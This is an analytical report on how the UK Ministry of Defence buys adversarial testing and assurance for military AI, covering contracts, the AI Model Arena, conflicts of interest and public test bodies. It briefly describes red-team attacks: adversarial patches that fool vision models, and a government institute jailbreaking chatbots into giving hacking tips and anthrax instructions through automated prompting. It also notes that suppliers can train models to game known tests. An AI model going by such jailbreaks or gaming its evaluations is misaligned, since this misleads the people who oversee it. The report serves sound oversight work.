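A framework is a list of suppliers who have qualified to compete for later jobs. The largest framework for military AI decision tools is Digital Decision Accelerators for Defence, which the Ministry of Defence (MOD) set up in January 2026 mainly to supply ASGARD, the Army's programme for finding and striking targets faster. It is an "open" framework, so the MOD can reopen it to new suppliers. According to the MOD's *Digital Decision Accelerators for Defence (DDAD) Open Framework* (2025), the framework concentrates on the "Decide" stage, between sensing a target and acting on it.

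It has five lots, covering data integration, tools for developing models, applications, computing near the front line, and services. None is for assurance or testing. A project might be able to buy a test under services, which include consulting and proof-of-concept work, but the MOD does not mention this possibility.

The Ministry of Defence (2026) describes the £180 million as a ceiling over four years, not a spending commitment. It entered the value of each of the 26 suppliers' contracts as £1 because a place on the list brings no work by itself. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* (2026) says it is unclear how much each firm will get. The UK Defence Journal and CSIS both put the framework at £900 million, probably by adding up its five lots, which the ministry listed at £180 million each. But the ministry also stated that lots may share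 their value, so they appear to draw on the same money.

Small firms faced several obstacles to joining the framework. They had 20 days from the tender notice to submit their first response, although the MOD had announced the framework earlier in the summer. Before any award they needed Cyber Essentials Plus, a government-backed security certificate, and ISO 9001, a quality-management standard. In most lots, only about seven candidates advanced past the first round, in which the question on relevant experience and past contracts counted for twice as much as any other. A testing company with only a few research contracts would have struggled in that round. Candidates who advanced then had to complete a financial assessment, further written questions and a half-hour presentation. The MOD offers help with security clearances only to firms that have already won a place.

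The MOD wrote that 14 of the 26 successful suppliers were small or medium-sized UK firms, but marked only 11 that way in the individual entries. The list includes Faculty, QinetiQ, Deloitte and the drone and AI companies Anduril and Helsing. It does not include Advai or Mindgard, a UK company that sells AI red teaming. Either could work as a subcontractor or bid when the framework reopens.

Deloitte, Rowden and Applied Data Science Partners hold places on this framework as well as DAIC contracts. All three can therefore advise the MOD on AI and sell AI services to the Army. The overlap is most awkward for Deloitte, because ASGARD's suppliers may have to meet assurance processes that Deloitte helped to design. The MOD recorded that it had assessed the framework for conflicts of interest, but the notices do not include its findings.

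### What the registers show

Several better-known companies appear in the registers, mostly for other kinds of work. Contracts Finder (2021) records a Dstl call for AI that could defend computer networks by itself, and Dstl's *Open Call* (2021) names the engineering consultancy Frazer-Nash as the supplier. Bidders could propose adversarial machine learning as a technique, but the purpose was to defend networks rather than to find faults in AI. Frazer-Nash then led a three-year programme of more than 100 research projects on the same subject, and Frazer-Nash (2025) announced a two-year successor. The programme was a collaboration across the industry, so other firms presumably did much of the research. Contract notices normally name only the main supplier, so an adversarial testing specialist could have worked under Frazer-Nash without appearing in the registers.

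There appears to be no public MOD or Dstl contract with Faculty, Frazer-Nash, QinetiQ or BAE Systems for testing AI. The 2023–24 edition of DASA's *Defence and Security Accelerator funded contracts* (2023) lists an award to Faculty for using language models in simulation and command. QinetiQ's DASA awards from the year before include funding for antennas and an energy-storage device modelled on slime mould.

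The Ministry of Defence also appears to have no contract with Mindgard. This is more surprising, because red teaming is Mindgard's main business and the company won a national prize for innovative small cyber firms, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *AI Red Teaming Provider Mindgard Named UK's Most Innovative Cyber SME* (2024).

The table sets the confirmed awards for attacking or assuring AI beside others that are easily mistaken for them.

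| Start | Buyer | Supplier | Value | Work | Attacks or assures AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2021 | Dstl | Frazer-Nash | About £952,000 | AI for defending networks | No |
| Sept 2022 | Dstl | City, University of London | £149,717 | Explainability methods for finding weaknesses in machine vision | Attacks |
| Sept 2022 | DASA | Advai | £296,415 | "One shot" attack on computer vision | Attacks |
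| Jan 2023 | DASA | Advai | £314,434 | Physical patches against computer vision | Attacks |
| 2023–24 | DASA | Faculty | £149,950 | Language models for simulation and command | No |
| Aug 2025 | MOD | Deloitte | £180,000 | Advice on the AI Passport, common standards for adding AI to military equipment | Related standards work |
| Dec 2025 | MOD (DAIC) | Deloitte | Unpublished share of a £17.5m ceiling | Client-side support on AI assurance | Assures |
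| Dec 2025 | MOD (DAIC) | Advai | Unpublished share of the same ceiling | Data science, including evaluation of AI | Partly |
| Jan 2026 | MOD | 26 suppliers | Up to £180m | Decision tools, mainly for ASGARD | No testing lot |
| Jan 2026 | MOD | Logiq Consulting | £227,180 | "Test Assurance" | Not stated |

The AI Passport row comes from Contracts Finder's *AI Passport* (2025). The Ministry of Defence (2026) described Logiq's contract, in the last row, only as "Test Assurance Procurement", which could refer to testing any kind of software or equipment.

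Only three of these contracts clearly paid someone to find ways of defeating AI. Together they were worth £760,566, and the last ended in December 2023. The true total must be higher, since it would include Advai's earliest DASA projects, its second phase with Dstl, the Navy's comparisons and the Arena. The confirmed spending is less than 0.5% of the £180 million ceiling for decision tools.

The registers also leave out details of some work that the MOD paid for. The MOD says it heavily redacted both the requirement and the contract for *Project Black Opal*, an Army AI contract bought through the government's cloud-services catalogue. One military research contract from January 2026, worth £69,099.75, has no description in Contracts Finder (2026) beyond the website's standard explanation of what an awarded contract is. Either contract could include adversarial testing.

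Civil bodies are sometimes more open than the Ministry of Defence. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts* (2024) has the method in its title. In September 2025 Advai signed a £280,560 contract, listed on Find Tender as *AI Live Testing Support*, with what appears to be a civil customer. It is worth nearly as much as either of Advai's DASA awards, and its title, unlike theirs, refers to testing rather than research.

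### Three months to sign a contract

The MOD's fast-track procurement route, open since April 2026, covers off-the-shelf products as well as software and AI. It is intended to award contracts in three months, which CSIS compares with an earlier average of six and a half years for contracts worth more than £20 million. The gap is narrower for smaller purchases. Under the old rules, DAIC opened its five-lot competition on 30 September 2025 and concluded the contracts 11 weeks later, on 16 December. It had given the market nearly three months' notice before opening the competition.

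The new lane leaves little time for testing if hiring a testing firm takes 11 weeks, as it did at DAIC. Suppose a project team wants to buy a vision system in three months and on the first day starts a competition for a firm to attack it. At DAIC's speed, the testers would arrive with about two weeks left. If the supplier handed over the model at once, the testers could take a baseline and try some digital attacks, but they would probably not have time for outdoor trials or a retest.

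The team could avoid this by already having a testing firm under contract, ready to start when the first bids come in. Advai's data science contract may allow a similar arrangement, since DAIC can order help with "emerging priority Defence challenges" up to the spending limit. But the contract provides one team for DAIC's own programmes, and that team would soon be overstretched if projects across the MOD relied on it. This is a good argument for the separate assurance route that CSIS proposes.

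Otherwise the team can accept the supplier's own test results, or sign first and test later. The supplier's results are quick to get, but the supplier chose the attacks and wants the sale. Testing after signature is better if the contract lets the MOD withhold payment or cancel when the system fails. Without such a clause, the MOD will have lost most of its bargaining power by the time it learns of a weakness, and the unit waiting for the equipment will be pressing for it anyway.

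CSIS wants fast-lane contracts to require each round of work to produce evidence in proportion to its risk rating before the next round begins. This would spread testing over the course of the contract. CSIS also wants money set aside for monitoring and retraining throughout the system's life, because contracts too often treat this work as an optional extra. The Army may replace a model within a year of buying it, so an adversarial test report from the time of purchase may no longer describe the model in use.

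A riskier CSIS proposal is to create a faster approval route for routine updates, such as retraining a model on new data from the same kind of operation, and keep full requalification for bigger changes. The reasoning is sound, since the European Defence Agency warned in 2025 that military AI needs updating faster than anyone can repeat a full qualification. But a routine update may still create a new weakness that an attacker could exploit, so even the fast route would need to include new adversarial testing, most of it automated.

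Automated tests could also run before the three months begin. If suppliers submitted their models to a permanent test platform, a project team could have the results when it starts its purchase, and save its limited time with human testers for the one or two models it might buy.

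## The AI Model Arena, a government test platform developed with a private company

The MOD already has a pilot of such a platform. DAIC announced the AI Model Arena in November 2025, and it went live in March 2026, according to *AI in defence*, an article on supplier disputes by the law firm Hogan Lovells. Suppliers submit AI models, the Arena runs them through the same tests, and the best go forward to the MOD's buyers. DAIC developed it with Advai, and most public detail about how it works comes from the company.

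### From a use case to a shortlist

DAIC begins with a use case, a job that part of defence wants AI to do, such as finding vehicles in drone footage. It gives industry a description of the job and some initial requirements. Fawcett (2025), in *The AI Model Arena*, an article on Advai's website, explains that Advai works with the customer to design tests that give buyers the evidence they need. Suppliers then submit trained models through a common API (a standard connection between programs), and all models undergo the same tests. The results appear on a secure dashboard with live leaderboards.

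The Defence AI Centre says the Arena can assess up to 100 models at once and narrow the field in phases. This is a planned capacity, and no one has reported testing that many. Suppliers receive feedback to help them improve their models. The strongest models move on to the Defence Tech Scaler, one of the MOD's existing routes for new products, and procurement teams then investigate them further.

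DAIC scores each model on performance, reliability, robustness and security, but its announcement does not define these terms. For Fawcett, reliability means consistent behaviour in normal conditions, robustness in "edge conditions" and security in adversarial ones. Thick fog would test a vehicle detector's robustness, for example, and a printed patch would test its security. Elsewhere on its website, Advai uses "robustness" to include resistance to attacks, as most of the field does. A high robustness score from the Arena therefore does not necessarily mean that anyone attacked the model.

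Testing every detector on the same images works well for fog but less well for attacks. The detector most like the model that Advai used to design the patch in those images will probably do worst, much as the simulated roof decals beat one model and barely affected another. Designing a new attack for each model, with the same attack budget, would be fairer but would take far more computing for 100 models. Advai does not say which approach it uses, or whether suppliers hand over the model itself or only let the Arena send it images. Without the model itself, Advai could not run a full white-box test.

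The third partner is the National Security Strategic Investment Fund (NSSIF), a government fund that invests in technology useful for national security. DAIC and Advai both name it as a partner, but neither says whether it paid for the platform or helped in some other way.

### The first competition on record

The public record appears to contain no use case from the Arena's first five months. Then, on 3 September 2026, DAIC opened a competition through the Ministry of Defence's *UK4 Notice*. Taskforce RAID, the unit set up in June to speed AI to the front line, sponsored it. The MOD wanted object detection for autonomous land drones that work as a swarm. It called the competition "new", which may mean there had been earlier ones, but it did not name any.

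| Date in 2026–27 | Step |
|---|---|
| 9 September | Online session on the use case, the dataset and the method of evaluation |
| 16 September – 11 October | Stage 1: suppliers show how their models perform |
| 14–30 October | Stage 2: those who advance work with military users on more representative data |
| From 30 October | Evaluation |
| Early 2027 | Stage 3: selected suppliers develop their models further |

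The MOD's indicative dates had Stage 1 ending on a Sunday and Stage 2 beginning the following Wednesday. People could hardly review dozens of models by hand in that time, so the plan must have relied on automatic scoring.

Entrants had to register on both the Arena and the Commercial X Dynamic Market, a list of approved suppliers. The Ministry of Defence said in *Commercial X Dynamic Market* (2025) that it wanted the list to help firms cross the "valley of death", the gap between a promising product and a real order. Stotles' *UK4 Notice*, a copy of the tender on a commercial tracking site, gives a closing date of 15 September, which left unregistered firms 12 days to register. It also gives a value of £2.5 million, which probably covers development work by the successful suppliers, not the cost of running the Arena.

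In early December 2026 no results appeared to be public. The lack of winners is unsurprising, since Stage 3 had not started. But if DAIC kept to its timetable, it must by then have known how many suppliers entered Stage 1 and how many went through. It could have published both numbers without revealing anything about the models. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell even roughly how many models the Arena has tested.

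Later in September the MOD opened another competition for drone-swarm AI, which does not appear to have used the Arena. The Ministry of Defence's *British companies to access prized Ukraine data to develop AI drone swarms* invited firms to submit proposals for using Ukrainian battlefield imagery, with places for up to 12. Taskforce RAID coordinates that competition as well, according to LB.ua's *Британські оборонні компанії отримають доступ до української ШІ-платформи Avengers Labs* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. So within one month the taskforce was choosing some swarm developers by testing their models and others, at least at first, by reading their proposals. This may be because Ukraine has to clear each firm under its export controls before giving it access to the data. Still, the Arena is not yet the usual route for firms to bring AI to the MOD. Advai calls it the "front door" to the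 MOD's AI problems, but firms can also submit ideas to the taskforce through a separate route, though the Ministry of Defence's *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)* warns that doing so does not enter them in any competition.

### Who pays for it and who owns it

No budget or contract specifically for the Arena appears to be public. The taskforce received £100 million in the Defence Investment Plan, but the MOD has not said that any of it pays for the platform. The nearest public price is for a different product, an Advai service that includes comparing models and making them more robust. The government's G-Cloud catalogue lists it at £30,000 a month per licence, or £360,000 a year.

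Fawcett writes that the Arena can evaluate up to 20 times more models than a traditional pilot, in half the time and for less money. He gives no costs or dates from any pilot, so outsiders can't check the comparison. An automatic test plausibly costs less per model than a field trial, but the two produce different evidence.

Ownership is also unclear. Fawcett describes the Arena as Advai's platform and says the company is adapting it from its earlier work with the Royal Navy. DAIC says it developed the tool "in partnership" with Advai and NSSIF. CSIS treats DAIC as the operational owner, meaning that DAIC runs the Arena but does not necessarily hold the rights to it. Most likely, Advai owns much of the underlying software, since some of it seems to predate DAIC's involvement, and the MOD has a licence to use it. No public document confirms this.

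The test data and the code could have different owners. DSEI Gateway's *UK to launch AI Model Arena to support suppliers* (2025), from the news service of a London arms fair, reports that suppliers' models would be tested with either open-source data or data from the MOD. Presumably the MOD keeps the rights to its own images, but Advai may own the attacks it designs and the scripts that turn raw results into scores. If so, and the MOD changed testing companies, it could compare next year's models with this year's only if its contract let it keep and rerun the old tests.

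Suppliers also have reason to care where their models are held and who can access them, because a trained model may be a small AI firm's most valuable asset. Advai says its tools can run on a customer's own secure servers. If DAIC hosts the Arena that way, suppliers could submit models without sending them to another company. Neither DAIC nor Advai has said publicly where the models are held or who can access them.

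### What a screening test leaves out

DAIC presents the Arena as a way to sort models before the "more comprehensive testing" that precedes deployment. In the same announcement, it predicts that the approach will "ultimately deliver the same insight as more intensive review techniques". That may be possible for a tool that searches documents on an office computer, but it is much less plausible for a detector on a vehicle.

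In a test of the model alone, the detector receives image files. On a land drone, it receives video from a camera that shakes and gets muddy. It may run on a small processor in a compressed version that makes slightly different mistakes from the one the supplier submitted. Other software sets how many frames must show a target before the drone reports it. These differences can hide a weakness, for example if an adversarial patch fools the detector for only a fraction of a second, or add one, if the compressed model is easier to fool. In a swarm, one drone's false report might send several others to the wrong place.

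The Arena's security score could therefore understate or overstate a model's security. The camouflaged Peugeot showed how misleading a test on simulated images can be. Stage 2 of the swarm competition should reduce the problem, because it draws on feedback from live exercises. Somebody still has to test the finished drone with its own camera, processor and radio links.

People may also start using a model for something it was not bought for. Hogan Lovells describes a hypothetical product, Raven Assist, that a defence organisation buys to sort sensor data for analysts. A contractor later connects it to another system, and its output becomes one of several inputs to a decision about where to send a drone. The firm argues that no evaluation before deployment can settle the questions this raises. If the Arena had scored Raven Assist on sorting data, the score would still be accurate, but a commander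 could learn very little from it about the new use.

CSIS wants to turn what it calls a "working pilot" into permanent infrastructure. It proposes ringfenced funding, more use cases and secure facilities where DAIC could test at the right classification level. Dstl would supply those facilities and help design tests and adversarial conditions, while the MOD's commercial staff would buy extra capacity when the pilot did not have enough. CSIS also wants a published forward plan so that suppliers know what to expect.

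The case for classified facilities is strong because a test for a front-line detector needs realistic images of enemy equipment and attacks that work, and the MOD can't put either on an open system. But it would have to sponsor security clearances for small firms, or let them submit a model without seeing the data. Otherwise the most important tests would be open mainly to companies that already work in defence. Dstl's involvement would also make the MOD less dependent on Advai's judgement, because government scientists would know how the attacks work, though CSIS doesn't stress this benefit.

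CSIS's other main proposal is to link the Arena to monitoring in service. DAIC would specify how Arena results feed into the documents that record each model's performance and risks. The unit using the model would compare its behaviour with that baseline, and a large enough change would trigger a new evaluation. For example, a detector might find 92% of vehicles in the Arena, and the contract might require a retest if the figure drops below 85%. But a unit in the field rarely learns about the vehicles its detector missed, so it can't calculate the figure. It would need people to check a sample of the footage, or a substitute measure such as a fall in the model's average confidence. An enemy's patch may leave that average almost unchanged if only a few vehicles carry it, so such monitoring would catch gradual decline better than deliberate attack.

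### How neutral the Arena is

DAIC calls the Arena "vendor-neutral". An MOD spokesperson told DSEI Gateway that every supplier gets the same problem and is assessed automatically against the same criteria. This protects suppliers from a judge who prefers a familiar company or a better presentation, which is an improvement on choosing between written bids. However, people still choose the criteria, and if those are skewed, the automatic assessments will be too.

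Take two invented models with scores out of 100.

| | Performance | Reliability | Robustness | Security | Equal weights | Half the weight on performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 85 | 70 | 40 | 71.3 | 77.5 |
| Model B | 80 | 80 | 75 | 65 | 75.0 | 76.7 |

Model B ranks higher if the four categories count equally, but Model A ranks higher if performance counts for half. DAIC has not published its weights or said whether it combines the scores. Setting a minimum security score would be safer for a system that an enemy will try to deceive, because a model could not then make up for a security score of 40 by doing well on ordinary images.

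Advai helps to design the tests, so its other commercial interests could bias them. The company says that it breaks AI and does not make it. If that is true, it has no detector of its own competing on the platform and no reason to favour a similar one. A large defence contractor running the same platform could rarely make that claim.

Advai's data science contract with the Ministry of Defence allows it both to build early AI tools and to advise on other suppliers' products. It could therefore build a prototype for DAIC, then help test commercial products that do the same job. It could also score a supplier's model in the Arena and separately advise DAIC on that supplier. This might make its advice better informed, but a supplier who lost would have reason to ask whether Advai's scoring and advisory teams had shared information.

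Advai's work on improving models creates a different conflict of interest. DASA credits the company with a system that automatically retrains AI models in the field, and Advai sells consultancy to make models more robust. Because Advai helped to set the test, it would be an obvious company for a supplier with a poor security score to ask for help. Advai would then profit from tests that are hard to pass without its advice. If the MOD bought the retraining system, Advai might also end up testing models that its own product had altered. There is no public evidence that any of this has happened. Auditors face a similar conflict, and regulators limit the consultancy they can sell to the companies they audit.

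The public safeguards are the identical tests, the automatic scoring and what Fawcett calls a "clear, auditable evidence trail". These would help a reviewer establish whether Advai treated two models differently, but they would not stop Advai from selling advice to an entrant. The tender documents for DAIC's support contracts may contain conflict-of-interest rules, but the public notices do not. DAIC could deal with most of the problem by barring Advai from paid work for entrants during a competition and for some time afterwards, and by asking Dstl or a rival testing firm to repeat a sample of the results.

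### Training for the score

Even a neutral test loses value once suppliers learn how to pass it. Fawcett acknowledges that developers can train models to do well on known tests without making the models reliable. He argues that the Arena avoids this by using varied, changing scenarios instead of a fixed dataset. That helps only if Advai keeps changing the scenarios. If a supplier can repeatedly submit a model, read the feedback and adjust the model, the supplier will gradually learn how to do well on those scenarios.

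Chance also inflates the top score. Suppose 100 suppliers submit models that would each find 80% of vehicles in the long run, and the Arena tests each model on 400 vehicles. The standard error of each score is 2 percentage points. If the models' errors are independent, the top model will typically score about 85% and the bottom one about 75%, even though all are equally good. In the same way, a single supplier that submits 20 versions of the same model and keeps the best result can expect to gain nearly 4 points. DAIC can correct for this by retesting the finalists on images that none of them has seen, and it can use the new data in Stage 2 to do so.

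The security score is the easiest to inflate, because a developer can train a model to resist the particular attacks in the test and leave it weaker against new ones, as happened with the repaired car detector. The OECD's *Advai robustness assessment of a facial verification system against adversarial attacks* lists a similar shortcoming, that the attacks tested may not cover every real situation, especially as attackers find new methods. If every supplier trains against the same set of attacks, their models may also end up with the same blind spots, and an enemy who finds one could use it against several British systems at once.

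The usual defences are to keep the test images secret, limit the number of submissions and replace the attacks regularly. LB.ua reports that Ukraine's Avengers Labs will let British firms train and test models inside a protected environment but not download the images. In the Arena, however, secrecy conflicts with DAIC's promise to give suppliers feedback that helps them improve. If DAIC tells a firm that its detector fails on patched lorries seen from above, the firm may fix the general weakness or simply train on more patched lorries. DAIC could give that feedback freely in the early rounds, then choose the winners using attacks it has never described.

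## Why the Ministry of Defence buys testing, and what it can do itself

Few people in the MOD can design those undisclosed attacks. For *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026) asked officials and companies how they cope with this shortage. They held 15 interviews between August and October 2025, covering defence, national security and policing. The study comes from CETaS, a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute (the UK's national institute for AI), with support from Imperial College London.

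Interviewees saw "pockets of excellence" in how defence judges the safety, performance and legality of equipment in general, but described its AI assurance as "nascent" and "in an exploratory phase". Several called outside firms "critical", because defence lacks the skills and resources to do all the work itself. According to the study's footnotes, that word came from two interviews and a focus group, all with the public sector, rather than from firms with services to sell. However, 15 interviews across three sectors is a small sample, and the study was meant to help the market grow. It is good evidence of what some officials think, but not of how many military systems go untested.

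The intelligence agencies mostly test in-house. They adopted AI earlier, when there was little outside assurance to buy, and they already employed people who could do the testing. One agency reviews its models, traces their origins and audits them itself, and uses outside tools only for certain specialist tasks. A government interviewee thought that national security "generally" did assurance well, but this was probably an insider's view, and there are no public test results to check it against. Defence would find the agencies hard to copy because it is far larger, its organisations govern AI in different ways, and it is short of people, secure computers and data.

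### Why officials buy

The best-documented reason the Ministry of Defence buys testing is a shortage of skills. In *Laying the Groundwork*, it reported that finding enough suitably qualified and experienced people was the most significant challenge in all its organisations' statements. It also warned of duplicated work where an organisation isn't mature enough to be an intelligent customer, a buyer with the expertise to specify, judge and challenge what it buys. Such an organisation can't test a model and will also struggle to choose somebody to test it.

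Firms can start testing sooner because they already have staff and tools, while a new government test centre must first recruit, build and get security approval. The evidence on cost is weaker. The study's claims that outside testing is available immediately and that industry bears the cost of hiring come from industry interviewees. A firm recovers its hiring costs through its fees, so the MOD saves money only if other customers share those costs. Such sharing is likely for a project that needs one test a year, but less likely for a department that needs one every week.

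Officials also want independent testing. Several told Karner and colleagues that vendors who vouch for the safety of their own products are marking their own homework. In-house testing has a similar problem, because a government team may go easy on a system its colleagues built. The MOD would therefore have reason to use outside testers even if it could hire everyone it wanted, and most MOD organisations have sought outside challenge while developing AI. Hiring several firms also helps, since one may find an attack that another missed.

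### Why they hesitate

A realistic test may need images of enemy equipment and details of how British forces will use the system, much of which is classified. The MOD can share classified material only with people who have security clearances, and sometimes only with "List X" contractors, which are approved to hold it on their own premises. Police forces similarly can't describe sensitive needs to the whole market, so they return to the same few vetted companies and worry about becoming locked in to them.

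Buyers also have no certificate to rely on, so when a firm finds no flaws, they can't easily tell whether the firm is any good at attacking. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set out the government's plan for the wider market in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), which led to an AI Assurance Consortium chaired by BCS, the professional body for computing. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (June 2026), the consortium will spend its first year on a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a study of the information that assurance firms need from clients. Certification will come later and will probably start with auditing.

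CSIS proposes that the MOD accept the civil certificate, once it exists, as a first qualification for defence work and add its own requirements. The precedent is Cyber Essentials, which many MOD contractors already need. But a certificate designed for auditors may be weak evidence that a firm can fool a camera. The MOD could add a practical exam, for example by giving each applicant a model with a planted weakness and a week to find it.

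Some of the distrust is about control. One interviewee told Karner and colleagues that a process would not be trustworthy if all development took place "outside of Crown control", meaning state control. Others worried about suppliers' own supply chains and about where firms keep government data. Another objection is to assurance itself. One official said that colleagues see it as "standing still and thinking about the problem" and value it less than delivery. A project team with that attitude is unlikely to buy a test unless it is required to.

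### Why small firms stay away

A testing firm has to recruit specialists, get them security clearance and build software before it knows whether it will win a second contract. Advai's two published DASA contracts each lasted about a year, and some public funding ends sooner. The Alan Turing Institute's *Defence & Security Grand Challenge*, a 2024 call for AI security research, offered £50,000 to £200,000 for projects of three to six months. The projects had to finish by 31 March 2025, the end of the government's financial year, and further funding was not guaranteed. The call was for research led by academics, but a small company funded on the same terms would have to find another customer, pay its specialists out of savings or let them go when the project ended.

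A firm can end up worse off for taking a contract if the MOD takes the intellectual property. Suppose a firm spends £400,000 building an attack tool for a job that pays £300,000. It can recover the other £100,000, and make a profit, by using the tool for other customers. If the MOD takes the rights, the firm loses £100,000 and must start its next job without the tool. A large contractor can absorb that loss, but Karner and colleagues report that a startup may be unable to take on work that is high-risk, has uncertain funding or stops it keeping its own tool.

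CSIS wants the MOD to review how its contracts treat intellectual property that a small supplier owned before the contract. The MOD has good reason to want some rights to it, because it needs to repeat the tests whenever a model changes. A licence to run and adapt the tool for defence would meet that need and still leave the firm with a product to sell.

Firms also struggle to work out what defence will want. They seldom see its training data or learn how units will use a system. Some concentrate on frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models, although the MOD also has to test many other kinds of AI, such as object detectors. Much of the UK's defence funding for autonomy was not due until 2027, according to Karner and colleagues, so firms have been asked to prepare before the demand has fully arrived.

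### What public bodies can test

Dstl is best placed to attack front-line systems because its scientists can work with classified information about British equipment and enemy threats. It doesn't publish how many of its 4,800 or so staff work on adversarial AI. Dstl's *AI and data science*, a page from about 2021, describes an AI Lab that connects such work across the organisation and advises the MOD on the threats from machine learning. Dstl also set up a Defence Centre for AI Research with the Turing. ITPro's *Government launches Defence Centre for AI Research* lists the centre's research topics, which include learning from little data, wargaming, managing several sensors and ethics. The launch did not create a service that would attack a project team's detector on request.

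Dstl also builds AI. It developed ANVIL, a vision system that soldiers can retrain, as part of a kit now going to three Army units, so someone outside Dstl should do the adversarial testing of ANVIL. Dstl's place in the MOD has also changed. The Ministry of Defence's *National Armaments Director Group* lists Dstl in the same group as much of the MOD's equipment-buying organisation. This should make it easier for test results to reach buyers, but it also means that the scientists who might fail a system work for the same director as the officials who want to buy it.

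According to Karner and colleagues, the MOD uses an in-house Experimentation and Trials Unit for tests in realistic environments. Such a unit can find out whether a detector works on a muddy vehicle when tired soldiers are operating it, but somebody would have to design an adversarial pattern before the unit could test it. The unit's staff numbers and budget do not appear to be public.

The AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023, has far more money for attacking AI, but it works mainly on frontier models. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report, says the institute has about 100 staff and £360 million of government backing. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, puts its annual budget at about £66 million. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more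 funding to guard against AI risks*.

The institute's red team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot at the time. In another test, it used an algorithm to send thousands of prompts to a chatbot until the chatbot produced instructions for making anthrax. These skills would transfer well to testing a military planning assistant built on a commercial language model, but less well to testing a drone's camera, and there is no public evidence that the institute tests such systems. The MOD's plan to explore ways of evaluating "any model" with the institute would therefore involve work that is unfamiliar to the institute.

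The institute's access to models is also insecure. It has no legal power to make companies share them (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* cites reports from September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. In October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The MOD is in a stronger position with its own suppliers because it can make access a condition of the sale.

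Even the institute buys help. DSIT (2025) lists a £2.3 million contract for a company called Smarter Society to administer a fund for outside evaluations of frontier models. The contract ran for just over five months and ended on 31 March 2025, the same day as the Turing's projects.

The Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) is a partnership rather than a test house. It was announced with £8.2 million from the government's Integrated Security Fund (LASR, 2024). Its partners include the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford, Queen's University Belfast and the innovation company Plexal. Plexal also lists Dstl, the intelligence agency GCHQ and the National Cyber Security Centre as partners. LASR's *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth* describes the laboratory's work as research, partnerships and turning research into products. In 2026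 LASR invited proposals on AI supply chains, where a ready-made model may carry hidden risks.

Research of this kind can answer questions that a single test can't. One topic in the Turing's 2024 call was whether compressing a model to run on a small device makes the model easier to attack. The evidence at the time was mixed, so it is safest to test the compressed version that a drone will carry.

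The newest public body is the Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which maintains the UK's measurement standards. DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) records a £10.5 million contract, awarded without competition, that runs from April 2026 to March 2030. ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* describes the Centre as part of the £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund. If the fund covers the whole contract, about £500,000 is left for other recipients.

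Crick's *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* (2026) says the Centre asked for evidence by 9 October on which testing problems to tackle first. The Centre scheduled its launch for 10 November. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* says it will work on defining what a test measures, calculating uncertainty and making results comparable. It could, for instance, settle how firms should report an attack's success rate. The published targets in its contract are for numbers of research outputs, joint projects and events, and don't require it to test any particular number of systems.

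Police forces previously hired NPL to check the accuracy and bias of live facial recognition, and NPL subcontracted a private company. A public laboratory's name on a report therefore doesn't prove that public employees did the testing or learned how to do it.

GCHQ's contribution is Bailo, a free, open-source tool that stores AI models and their "model cards", structured records of what each model is for and how it performs. Reviewers check each card twice, once for technical matters and once for policy. Bailo can help an organisation keep track of which version of a model its reviewers approved, so that nobody relies on a test of a model that has since changed. It does not carry out adversarial tests itself.

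### Sixteen test sites run by QinetiQ

The MOD has long paid a private company to test its other equipment. In 2001 the government split up its defence research agency, keeping part of it as Dstl and turning the rest into QinetiQ. The Ministry of Defence's *LTPA Extension* states that QinetiQ won a 25-year agreement in March 2003 to operate MOD sites and carry out tests. A five-year extension worth £1,533.3 million now takes the agreement to 2033. The agreement covers 16 sites, where the work includes missile firings and training test pilots, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Major £1.5 billion defence contract with British firm ensures world-class equipment testing*. The extension averages about £307 million a year, more than 100 times the Centre for AI Measurement's £2.6 million.

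Under this agreement the state keeps the sites and the company runs them. Military testers still take part. Janes shows a joint military test squadron and a manufacturer testing the manufacturer's drone at Boscombe Down in July 2025. Janes also describes Droneworks, a service QinetiQ runs under the same agreement to give drone makers specialist assessment and help with engineering problems. Droneworks would be a sensible place to test AI on a flying drone, although Janes doesn't mention adversarial testing.

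The agreement's length gives QinetiQ a reason to invest. In May 2025 QinetiQ's *LTPA extension worth £1.54 billion to modernise test & evaluation* (2025) also announced a £166 million order for current investments in testing. The MOD says the agreement supports 825 companies, including 590 small and medium-sized ones. A similar arrangement for AI could give specialists steadier work than a series of research contracts, but one large company would decide which of them got it.

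A rival would find it hard to take over the test sites after QinetiQ had run them for 30 years. QinetiQ is also on the Army's framework for AI decision tools, so it could sell AI to the MOD while running sites where the MOD tests other companies' products.

More importantly, an official at a firing range can see when a missile misses its target, but an official who reads that a red team found no weakness in an AI system can't tell whether the system has none or the team failed to find one. The MOD therefore needs more expertise of its own to contract out adversarial testing than to contract out a range.

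### Five ways to organise testing

Karner and colleagues compare five arrangements, some already in use and some only proposed.

| Arrangement | Example | Main benefit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public laboratories | An AI assurance lab at MITRE, a US non-profit organisation | Specialist staff ready to test for several departments | Queues, and a civil lab may miss what goes wrong inside a larger military system |
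| In-house teams | Intelligence agencies | Tests fit the organisation, which builds up expertise | Expensive to set up, and knowledge may stay in one place |
| Outside firms | Police facial recognition tests | Available quickly, with a variety of methods | Uneven quality, and the buyer's staff don't gain the skills |
| A mixture | Government sets the standard and checks the result | Keeps competition while supporting organisations that lack skills | Staff may not trust the outside firms |
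| Competitions | The AI Model Arena | Sorts many models quickly | Hard to test AI built into a vehicle or a network |

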